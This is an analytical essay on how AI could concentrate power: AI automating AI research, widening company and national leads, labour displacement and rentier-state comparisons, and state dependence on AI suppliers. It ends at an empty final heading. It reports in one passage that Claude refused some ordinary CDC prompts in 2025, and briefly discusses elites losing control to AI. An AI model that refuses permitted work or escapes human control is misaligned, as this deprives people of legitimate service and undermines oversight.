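Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking, among other things, how much AI research AI itself performs. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and messages from July 2026 and sorted them into categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded each kind from no AI involvement to full autonomy. By this estimate, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means Claude did most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervised. More than 90% of the work involved at least collaboration with AI, but Claude did none of it with full autonomy.

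The rise from 1% to 26% in six months is remarkable, but it doesn't measure how much faster the research goes. If AI did that 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, the work would go about 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger, because AI also helps with most of the remaining work.

Other estimates are somewhat higher. In July, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, cited two that were based on researchers' own reports. The documentation for Anthropic's Mythos Preview model reported a fourfold gain in productivity, and a METR study reported a twofold gain. Both came with strong cautions. Anthropic's staff were also merging eight times as much code as before. Thomas Kwa, in METR's *Notes*, inferred from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled individual researchers' output. Code is a poor measure of research, though, and Todd thinks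 the gains were probably too small to cause a large acceleration.

If AI is speeding up research, models should be improving faster. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's scores on a benchmark index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR thought AI had probably caused much of the speedup but had no decisive evidence.

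*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) argues that Anthropic's progress sped up once, in late 2025, and that no feedback loop is needed to explain it. OpenAI's progress had made a similar one-time jump in 2024, roughly doubling in speed when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. AI agents were too weak at the time to have caused that jump. Anthropic's may have come later because the company was late to use the same training methods on a large scale.

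*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models from GPT-3.5 onward on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before the later training that turns it into an assistant. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), METR's analysis of these data, found that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. In the usual units, this means the probability a model gives to the correct next token used to rise by about 2% a year, on average, and now rises by about 17%.

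Automated research is only one possible cause. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. It may then have fixed the problem, applied two years of ordinary human research all at once and used the spare compute that had built up. The older data fit this explanation, because GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, which was almost three years older (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

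Loss is also a partial measure of progress because it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems (Kaplan, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), from the Swedish news site Techkoll, reports that METR estimates the acceleration at between fourfold and tenfold, depending on how it fits the trend. Two broad indices of model capabilities show no matching break in trend. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly.

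AI is still weak at some of the work that a self-sustaining loop would need. METR had models design new evaluations, but its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations from benchmarks with the length of the tasks that AI completes 80% of the time inside two companies. The extrapolations overestimated that length by a factor of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google.

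AI is very probably speeding up AI research, perhaps by a factor of two at the leading companies. Nobody has shown that this speed-up reinforces itself. Good evidence would be progress that keeps accelerating without a matching increase in chips or staff, but the leading companies have been adding chips at an enormous rate.

### Why the same lead could come to matter more

Cotra estimated in June 2026 that the top AI companies had been within a few months of one another for about two years. She worries that a lead of a few months will matter far more once AI greatly accelerates research.

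Suppose the number of AI workers of a given quality that a company can run grows fourfold a year. A company three months ahead of its nearest rival then has 4^0.25, or 1.4, times as many. If the leader then automates its research and begins to grow ten times as fast, it makes as much progress in three months as it used to make in thirty. When the rival reaches the same point three months later, the leader has 4^2.5, or 32, times as many workers. If the rival then speeds up in the same way, the ratio stays at 32 for as long as both keep growing at that rate, even though the rival is still only three months behind.

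The gap closes again if the leader reaches a limit, because the rival reaches the same limit three months later. The leader's power therefore depends on what it can do before the rival catches up. According to 80,000 Hours, an intelligence explosion might fizzle quickly and let the laggards catch up, or the leader might be far enough ahead to make its advantage last.

One response would be to keep several companies at the same level. Cotra thinks this would be hard to engineer, and a tighter race would leave each company less time to make its models safe. She is more interested in two rules. AI companies would have to sell outsiders access to any model they use internally, so that none could keep a superior AI workforce to itself. They would also have to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls to stop anyone, including the chief executive, from secretly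 training them otherwise.

Both rules need outside inspectors who can see what a company runs on its own computers. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, but a law would have to bind companies that don't want to give such access. Selling access to a model that can find flaws in important software could let people use it to do harm. A company could also technically comply with the rule on selling access while charging a price nobody can pay, or while keeping most of its chips for its own copies of the model. Models that obey the law would still face laws that conflict and leave gaps, and a government that can rewrite those laws could use the models for its own purposes.

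Pachocki has proposed limiting the pace of AI development instead. As Kaplan describes it, developers would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and none would cross a limit until it had become good enough at understanding and monitoring its AI. The limits are meant for safety, but they would also shrink leads, because other developers could catch up while the leader waited. A limit based on loss alone would be easy to get around, since a company could keep improving its models through reinforcement learning.

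### Could one country outgrow the rest?

Faster growth could also let one country produce most of the world's output without attacking anyone. If a country with 25% of world output, roughly the American share, used AI to grow 30% a year while the rest of the world grew 3%, its output relative to everyone else's would rise by a factor of 1.30/1.03, or about 1.26, every year. It would pass half of world output in about five years and 90% in about 14.

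The leader reaches 90% in 14 years only if the gap between the two growth rates lasts the whole time. If the other countries catch up to 30% growth after five years, the leader's share stops growing at just over half. If they grow at 20% from the start, the leader needs about 41 years to reach 90%. Growth of 30% is also a bold assumption, and most economists do not expect AI to accelerate growth much.

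Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) gives a reason a gap might widen. If AI and robots can do both mental and physical work, a country can turn its output into more labour, which produces more output. Larger economies could then grow faster than smaller ones, even with the same technology. Forethought illustrates this with the formula *Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*), where *Y*₀ is an economy's starting output and *k* is a constant. Under this formula, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size, so one that starts eight times as large as another also starts out growing eight times as fast.

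Trade complicates this, because countries that trade extensively grow together. A country with 25% of world output would face a bloc with the other 75%, and the bloc would outgrow it if they all had the same technology. To outgrow the others by excluding them from trade, a country would first need more than half of world output. Forethought finds it plausible that an AI lead could take the United States past half, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, its share would go from 25% to a little over 70%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

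Ending trade would be costly, since no country makes everything it needs. But a country whose economy doubled every year could recover quickly from a severe loss. It might even avoid the loss if threatening to stop trading persuaded other countries to trade on terms that preserved its lead.

Forethought thinks the strongest objection to the idea that one country could outgrow the rest of the world is that technology spreads. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades, partly by adopting technology developed elsewhere. To prevent this, the leading country would have to stop its own companies from selling abroad, though each would lose business by holding back. AI is also most valuable in combination with workers, factories and raw materials, most of which are in other countries. If an American AI helps a German factory build better robots, the robots and the machines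 that make them are in Germany. Forethought concludes that one country could probably outgrow the world only through a large, coordinated effort to stop copying. It thinks this is most likely if an alliance extended today's export controls on AI chips, or if a small group seized control of the leading country.

Resistance from other countries could also stop the leader from pulling ahead. Forethought sets aside the possibility of military intervention, but countries that expected to become irrelevant would have strong reason to act while they still could. They could withhold essential goods or threaten the leader's chip supply. If the leader were an alliance, it would also have trouble holding together. Members that had just helped to leave 49% of the world economy behind might wonder whether the stronger half of the alliance would do the same to them. Forethought replies that a shared ideology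 or binding commitments could reassure them, and that a single country would not have this problem because its government could stop any region from breaking away.

A country might also grow by claiming resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so a country that controlled the rest of the solar system would have access to far more energy. Forethought thinks claiming these resources would probably do more to keep a dominant country dominant than to make a country dominant in the first place, unless a modest head start was enough to claim nearly everything.

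### What has let followers catch up

So far, trailing AI companies have kept up well with the leader. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has risen 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. This faster progress did not give one company a lasting lead. OpenAI's o1 led at the end of 2024, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed it in March 2025, and OpenAI's o3 passed Gemini about two weeks later. According to nostalgebraist, Anthropic has since taken the lead.

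Ideas spread even when companies try to keep them secret. Forethought notes that OpenAI made similar systems much easier to build just by announcing o1 with a graph of how its performance improved as it used more compute to answer. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, copied and improved on American techniques to build R1, which it released in January 2025, only four months after the first version of o1. R1 was also open-weight, meaning DeepSeek published its parameters for anyone to run. Even open models small enough for a home computer were a year or less behind the frontier in 2025.

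Vincent and colleagues doubt that open-weight models are enough to spread power, because people also need money to profit from them and the best closed models may stay ahead or extend their lead. Chinese developers also have far less compute than their American rivals. If progress comes to depend on large experiments, copying an idea will help them less than it did with DeepSeek's R1.

Followers can also learn from the leader's products through distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a better model's answers. This gives the developer some of the benefit of the leader's research for much less than the leader paid. Anyone who can buy access can try it. The leader can prevent this by keeping its best model to itself, but then it earns nothing from that model directly. Protecting a research lead can therefore weaken the revenue loop that pays for it. Cotra's rule that companies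 must sell access to their internal models would tend to increase both revenue and copying.

Employees take knowledge with them when they change jobs. A researcher who knows which expensive experiments failed can save a competitor months of work, even without taking any files. Anthropic's founders brought this kind of knowledge from OpenAI.

Automation could close off some of the ways rivals catch up. A company that does its research with AI needs fewer people who know its secrets, so there are fewer for rivals to hire or for spies to recruit. The AI systems doing its research will not resign to start a competitor. A company far ahead in AI might also be much better at keeping hackers out. The leading companies have stayed close to one another during a period when people did most of the research and companies sold most of their best models, and neither condition is certain to last.

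### From economic to military power

All three loops create economic power first. Revenue and user data affect which companies survive and what they can charge. The research loop could also make a government dependent on one company for its security, because police forces and armies will increasingly need AI to defend against other people's AI. Cotra gives the examples of software flaws that only AI can find fast enough and drones that only other machines can stop. She suggests that if one company's models were far better than everyone else's, a government might have to rely entirely on those models, even for protection against the models themselves.

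The company could also keep its best models to itself and use them to develop weapons. Cotra thinks it plausible that these could threaten even the American military if progress were fast enough. The company would first have to build them, which takes factories, materials and time. Meanwhile, its data centres would be on some government's territory, and officials there could cut off the electricity or send in the police.

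A country that outgrew the others would face no such authority. Forethought thinks it could gain what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it dominate the world completely. It could buy more weapons than all other countries combined, or set the terms on which they could trade. Other countries would have to resist before the gap became too large, even though the leader might have done nothing by then except grow.

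## Replacing human labour and the bargaining power that comes with it

AI could shift power inside a country by ending the need for ordinary people's work, even if no company or country pulled ahead of the others.

If AI does work that people used to do, the argument goes, less of a country's income will go to workers and more to the owners of capital, meaning machines, buildings, software and everything else productive apart from labour. The government, which used to collect much of its revenue from wages, will have to collect it from the profits of companies that use AI. It will therefore lose a selfish reason to serve its citizens. 80,000 Hours points out that even a cynical government has gained from looking after people, because healthy and happy people work better, pay more tax and are less likely to rebel. Citizens who object could still strike, but only they would lose money, because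 the machines would keep working.

Employers may start moving away from human labour before AI can do the work. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and individuals to stop investing in skills that they think AI will soon have, which would leave fewer people able to compete with it. Employers must also pay payroll taxes and a minimum wage and follow safety rules for human workers, while AI systems have few equivalent costs.

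### When income moves from workers to owners

Whether more machines reduce workers' share of income depends on how easily machines can replace workers, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. Suppose wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of machines. If firms respond by using about 5% more machines per worker, the elasticity is 0.5. If they use about 20% more, it is 2.

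When the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers is below 1, the value of each machine falls faster than the number of machines grows, because there are too few people to work them. Workers' share of income therefore rises. When the elasticity is above 1, firms can keep adding machines and still find useful work for them, so the owners' share rises.

In the US, owners of capital get roughly 45% of income and workers get roughly 55%. If capital per worker grew by a factor of *k*, the ratio of capital income to labour income would become (45/55) × *k*^(1 − 1/*σ*) in the standard model, which treats *σ*, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, as fixed. If capital per worker grew 100-fold and the elasticity were 2, the ratio would be 0.82 × 10, or 8.2, and owners would get 89% of all income. If the elasticity were 0.5, the ratio would be 0.82 × 0.01, and they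 would get less than 1%.

The same model also shows what happens to wages, and how much output the economy would lose if everyone stopped working.

| Elasticity | Owners' share of income | Output per worker | Wages | Output lost if all workers stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 1.8 times as high | 3.3 times as high | 100% |
| 1 | 45% | 7.9 times as high | 7.9 times as high | 100% |
| 2 | 89% | 25.5 times as high | 5 times as high | 21% |

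Wages rise in every case, and they rise more with an elasticity of 2 than with 0.5. Workers could therefore lose most of their share of income while becoming five times as rich. But they would also lose most of their leverage. With an elasticity of 1 or less, production stops without workers, however many machines there are. With an elasticity of 2, a complete walkout would have cut output by 80% before the machines multiplied, but would cut it by only 21% afterwards. A real strike would do more damage at first, since the model assumes that firms have had time to rearrange production.

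Even the higher wages may not last. If a machine can do everything a worker does, nobody will pay the worker more than the machine costs, and machines may keep getting cheaper. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which wages grow while AI takes over some tasks, then collapse shortly before it can do all of them. So rising pay is poor evidence that workers' position is secure.

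### Was Piketty wrong about the past and right about the future?

In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the economist Thomas Piketty argued that the rich save more of their income and earn higher returns, so wealth keeps concentrating unless redistribution or a shock such as a major war interrupts the process. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, think he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about a world with advanced AI and robots.

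Trammell and Patel disagree with Piketty about the past because of the elasticity, which measures how easily capital replaces labour. The economist Raval explains that Piketty's model predicts a rising capital share only if the elasticity is above 1. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found robust evidence that capital does not easily replace labour in the United States. Albrecht, in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right*, also reports that most estimates are well below 1. Rich countries with more capital per worker also tend to pay a smaller share of income to capital's owners, which is consistent with these estimates.

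Trammell and Patel predict that AI will break this pattern. An extra hammer is of little use without another worker to swing it, but an extra robot that needs no operator is useful no matter how many robots there already are. Once machines can do every job, the share of income going to their owners would approach 100%.

The old estimates describe machines that needed people, so they neither refute nor support this prediction. The prediction assumes that AI and robots will eventually do all the work, and Trammell and Patel accept that the workers' share could increase if some important goods still require human labour. Suppose half of a hospital's costs pay for work that only people can do, and machines make the other half a hundred times cheaper. Wages for the human work then account for 99% of what the hospital spends. Almost complete automation could therefore have the opposite effect from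 complete automation, at least for the people whose work machines still can't do.

If Trammell and Patel are right, the distribution of wealth will matter much more than it does now. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone owned the same mix of assets, the income figure would rise to 0.75. The highest income figure Trammell and Patel found for any country was 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

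The real outcome could be worse, because people do not all own the same mix of assets. Poorer Americans hold much of their wealth in their homes, which contribute nothing to an automated economy, and 42% of Americans owned no shares in 2022. The fastest-growing companies are also increasingly private, so only large investors can buy into them. Private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% today. If investors tended to pool their capital, control would become even more concentrated.

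### Two accounts of what happens to government

Suppose a government taxes wages at 30% and income from capital at 20%. With the original 55–45 split, workers provide almost two-thirds of its revenue. If their share of income falls to 11%, they provide less than a sixth. But the economy is now about 25 times as large, so the government collects about 21 times as much revenue while depending much less on its people.

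Kulveit and colleagues think that this would weaken democracy, because the state could more easily ignore citizens who contribute little and would lose less by rolling back their rights. In the milder version of their scenario, which they call relative disempowerment, people live comfortably on benefits or investments while their influence over the economy and the state shrinks. The country might seem to be doing very well when measured by growth, crime or the quality of public services. In the harsher version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and some people struggle to afford basic necessities in a rich economy.

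*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) focuses on the incentives of the people and institutions at the top. The name comes from the "resource curse", the tendency of some states with oil or minerals to do less for ordinary citizens than countries with more varied economies. An oil state gets its money from oil, so educating its people brings it little extra revenue. Companies and governments that get their income from AI would face the same incentives, with much more at stake.

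The two accounts share most of their economics but differ about who ends up with power. Drago and Laine worry mainly that existing elites will remain in charge and stop investing in everyone else, which would be power concentration in the ordinary sense. Kulveit and colleagues consider this possible but think the elites could themselves lose control to AI. Their account also covers culture, where AI could come to produce and select most of what people read and watch.

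They also propose different remedies. Drago and Laine want better democratic institutions but doubt that these alone would stay stable once people had no economic value, so they also want developers to build decentralised technology that keeps people economically useful for as long as possible. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring and limiting AI's influence and strengthening human control over institutions, but admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

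### Oil states as a precedent

Both accounts rely on a comparison with rentier states, which live on income from oil or similar sources. Kulveit and colleagues add that such a state can use the money to keep the army and social elites loyal. Political scientists disagree about how much harm oil does to democracy.

Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) used data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997 and found that oil exports had a strong negative effect on democracy, even after accounting for other differences between states. The pattern also held outside the Middle East. Ross found some support for three explanations. Oil states tax little and spend a lot, which reduces demands for representation. They can afford larger security forces. Fewer of their people also move into the industrial and service jobs in which workers have historically organised. AI could have all three effects,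 although it would produce the third by pushing people out of jobs they already held.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) that comparing countries with one another can mislead, because bad government might stop a country both from becoming democratic and from developing any industry except oil. They instead followed the same countries over time, some from as early as 1800, and found that countries did not become more authoritarian as they relied more on oil and minerals. In many of their tests, these countries became more democratic.

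Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the relationship between oil and democracy had changed during that long period. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil. Then governments nationalised their oil industries and began to collect the money themselves. When Andersen and Ross reanalysed the data with this change in mind, they found that oil had hindered democracy since about 1980.

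If they are right, the danger depends on who collects the profits. A government that fails to tax AI companies may become poor and have to do what the companies want, but it does not become a rentier state. Taxing the companies heavily is the obvious remedy for economic inequality and could pay for generous benefits, but it would also give the government the kind of income that seems to have made oil states less accountable.

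The comparison with oil-rich states is weaker for countries that are already democratic, because much of the evidence concerns dictatorships that might have become democracies but did not. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil in the North Sea, and it still is. But the comparison may also understate the danger, because a government with oil money still needs people to serve as police, whereas AI might do that work.

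Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006) explains citizens' power differently, arguing that elites extended the vote because they feared revolution. Elites could have promised higher benefits instead, but citizens had good reason not to believe them, because elites could break the promise once the danger had passed. The vote made the promise credible by giving poorer people a lasting say over taxes and spending.

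According to this account, citizens' leverage comes from their ability to revolt, which they keep even if they lose their jobs. But industry made it easier for workers to organise by bringing them together in large numbers, and a population without work might find it harder to act together. Trammell and Patel reply that power can come either from being necessary for production or from being able to destroy things, and AI may give many more people the second kind. They do not want everyone to be able to threaten a catastrophe, and hope that people can find some milder way to spread power deliberately, though they have not worked out what it would be. A government that felt threatened by its citizens might also respond with repression, which AI could make much cheaper.

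### What the figures for 2026 show

American workers' share of income is at a record low. Wages and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). If the fourth quarter is similar, 2026 will be the first year below half since records began in 1929. The share fell because profits grew much faster than pay, so pay itself has not necessarily fallen.

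A second official measure of labour's share covers only businesses outside farming and includes an estimate for the work of the self-employed. It fell from 66.2% in late 1960 to 53.7% in the first quarter of 2026 (Phillips, 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*), then to 52.8% in the second quarter. AI cannot have caused most of this decline. The Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr, whose figures are quoted in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), dates its start to 2001, two decades before ChatGPT. Kulveit and colleagues describe the American labour share as stable at around 60% for over a century, which is hard to reconcile with this series.

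Employment data give more direct evidence of AI's effects. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records from ADP, which processes wages for other firms. It follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees each month, and ranks occupations by how much of the work AI could do.

They found no sign of widespread job losses. Total employment in these firms grew by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. Even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, it grew by about 4%. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). Older workers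 showed no comparable gap.

Firms had mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and base pay had hardly changed. Employment fell most in occupations where people mainly use AI to automate tasks, and was flat or rising where they use it to complement their own work. One would expect this pattern if AI were the cause, but not if interest rates or remote work were.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues nonetheless do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires, and some of the divergence between occupations began before ChatGPT. The gap is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys, and the ADP sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations.

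French evidence points the same way but suggests a smaller effect. *Generative AI*, a study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues that the Banque de France published in October 2026, compares over 1,500 occupations by how easily AI could perform or assist with their tasks. Since the end of 2022, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in the occupations where AI could do this most easily. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the shortfall at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. But fewer permanent contracts have ended as well, and total employment at firms that use AI intensively does not differ significantly from employment elsewhere. The fall in both hiring and departures could mean that people are staying in their jobs longer, which makes a first job harder to find but does not shrink the workforce.

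Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI was to blame for falling youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Hiring of young people had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). A weak economy explains a slowdown in both kinds of job more naturally than AI does. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), the French Treasury (DG Trésor) says it is too early to determine AI's total effect on employment, because researchers have only a few years of data and firms' use of AI is still modest.

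There is reasonable evidence that AI has made it harder for some young people to start a career, but no evidence yet that it has made workers in general unnecessary. None of these studies measures political power. A company might keep all its staff but no longer fear a strike because AI could do their work immediately. Most workers could also lose their jobs while the few thousand people who run the electricity grid could still bring the country to a halt by striking. The labour share doesn't measure political power either, since it counts a chief executive's salary as labour income and a retired nurse's dividends as capital income.

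More useful evidence would include how much strikes cost employers in automated industries, or how much of a government's revenue comes from taxes on wages. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest tracking AI's share of the economy separately from those of capital and labour, and the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. If citizens' leverage were declining, these measures might show it before election results did.

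### Acting while people still have leverage

Most people still work and governments still need their taxes, so voters in a democracy could vote now for laws that share the income from AI. Trammell and Patel think redistribution should become politically easier as AI replaces human labour. Governments keep some taxes low to encourage people to work hard and start businesses, and this reason disappears once machines do the work. Voters also tend to see inherited wealth as less deserved than wages.

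Taxing capital would be harder in practice, because capital can move. Suppose investors have equal amounts of capital in two countries, and one country raises its taxes. The investors keep their existing factories there but build all new ones in the other country. If capital earns 5% a year, the low-tax country has twice as much capital as the high-tax one after around a decade. If capital earns 100% a year, as it might in an economy of robots that build robots, this takes at most a year. Trammell and Patel therefore think that high capital taxes would need strong international agreement. They also expect agreement to become harder, since a tax haven could grow powerful enough to ignore the countries trying to punish it.

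80,000 Hours warns that elections may come too rarely to keep up if AI progress is very fast. A law passed while people have leverage does not preserve that leverage. Kulveit and colleagues argue that redistribution shifts the burden from the economy to the state. People who once supported the government through their taxes would depend on it for their income, which would give it power over them. Acemoglu and Robinson's problem of broken promises then returns. Citizens would have reason to doubt a government that no longer needed them, just as the crowd had reason to doubt an elite that would soon have nothing to fear from it.

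Broader ownership could help, because someone who owns capital does not have to rely on the government for income. Trammell and Patel suggest taxing large inheritances and subsidising small ones, perhaps with a payment to every newborn. Governments could also make it easier for small investors to pool their savings, or press fast-growing companies to sell shares to the public. Trammell and Patel would even consider limits on how quickly people can spend their capital, because anyone who spent it all could not earn it back in an automated economy.

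Spreading ownership gives people income more reliably than it gives them control. A citizen with one three-hundred-millionth of a national fund has no practical influence over how its managers vote its shares. The income is not completely safe either. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, but in 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half to help close a budget deficit, even though residents still had jobs and could vote him out. Individual shareholdings would be harder to take away than a state dividend, but they also depend on courts and on a government that respects property.

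Trammell and Patel consider it hopeless to try to keep human labour essential forever by steering technology. This is a serious challenge to Drago and Laine's hope of keeping people economically useful, because every company would profit from automating even if others held back. But technology that kept people useful for another ten or twenty years might still be very valuable, since it would give voters more time to change tax and ownership laws while they still had bargaining power.

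### From the workplace to the treasury

Replacing human labour first concentrates economic power, because owners of AI and machines gain income that used to go to workers and no longer have to bargain with them. It also concentrates political power once the government no longer relies on taxing wages and a general strike no longer threatens it. Even after most other work is automated, a government could still need people as soldiers and officials, and their refusal to cooperate could restrain it.

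In countries that import AI, workers could lose wages to machines whose profits go abroad, so the government would lose revenue from wages without gaining much from AI. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up. Trammell and Patel point out that these countries have grown quickly in recent decades by giving modern equipment to large numbers of underused workers, and that this advantage disappears once the equipment needs no workers. Their governments would come to depend less on their own citizens and more on foreign owners of capital.

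## The merging of private infrastructure with state authority

Governments that rely less on workers and taxpayers will rely more on whoever supplies their AI. A public function such as paying benefits or planning a military operation can run on a private company's models, cloud and data systems while officials remain formally in charge. Either the company or the state may then gain leverage over the other, or the two may want the same things, so that neither restrains the other. This last outcome is probably the worst for everyone else, because large companies and governments are among the few organisations strong enough to check each other.

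### How an agency comes to depend on a supplier

A government agency's dependence on a private AI system usually starts with a cheap trial. In August 2025, Anthropic and the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for US federal agencies, agreed to offer Claude to all three branches of government for $1. OpenAI had made a similar offer earlier that month. An agency that uses such a system only to draft letters can quickly drop it. Leaving becomes harder as the agency builds more of its work around the system, and it may also have lost the staff who used to do that work.

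Suppose a benefits agency pays $10 million a year for an AI system, and a rival offers an equally good one for $8 million. Moving the files, retraining staff and testing the new system would cost $9 million. Over a three-year contract the agency would save $6 million by switching but spend $9 million, so it stays. Its supplier could charge almost $11 million a year before switching would save the agency money. If the agency comes to rely on the system more, so that switching would cost $18 million by the next renewal, the supplier could charge almost $14 million a year.

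Raising prices is the mildest way a supplier can use this leverage. The supplier also decides what its next model will do and when to withdraw the old one, and its engineers may be the only people who can fix a problem. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a small example. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model. Nobody had meant to obstruct the agency, and Anthropic worked with the government to solve the problem, but public health officials still needed a company's help to get their questions answered.

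Stead and Hobbs worry that a company could also resist regulation if the government could not afford to lose its service.

### When a company restricts a service

Ukraine's army has relied on SpaceX's satellite internet service, Starlink, since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. That year, Ukraine asked SpaceX to switch on coverage near Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. Elon Musk, who controls the company, refused, and later wrote that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Musk had also ordered engineers to cut coverage around Kherson during a Ukrainian counteroffensive in 2022. SpaceX called that report inaccurate.

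Musk does not dispute that he refused to provide Starlink coverage over Crimea. A private citizen thus decided whether a state at war could carry out an operation, and Ukraine kept using Starlink because it had nothing comparable. In 2023 the US Department of Defense signed its own contract with SpaceX for service in Ukraine, which gave the supply a firmer basis than Musk's goodwill.

Microsoft had much less leverage in September 2025, when it disabled some cloud and AI services for an Israeli military intelligence unit. The Guardian had reported that the unit was using them to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. According to the newspaper's sources, the unit planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud.

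### What a government can do to a supplier

Like any customer, a government can cancel contracts, but it also makes the rules under which its suppliers operate. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the US president can require companies to put orders for national defence ahead of other work. Export licences are another source of leverage. In August 2025 the US government made two deals with chipmakers, neither of which needed a new law. Nvidia and AMD agreed to give it 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for permission to make those sales. The government also acquired about a tenth of Intel, paying with subsidies it had already promised the company.

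A government may hesitate to use these powers against a supplier it needs, though they seem overwhelming. In 2026 the US government used or threatened to use several of them against a company whose models it wanted to keep using.

### The terms that Anthropic would not drop

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, granted Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military customers allowed them to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see how the Department used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing these prohibitions.

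In autumn 2025 the Department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered that every AI contract include similar wording. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law could not settle his objection.

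The Department held that elected leaders and their appointees decide how the military fights, within the law, and that a supplier should have no veto. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. By his account, Anthropic's leaders told the Department at a meeting in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to either prohibition.

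Michael's other main example was an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about using Claude in a sensitive operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) notes press reports that the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei had assured the Department the company did not object to that use.

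### The ultimatum and the ban

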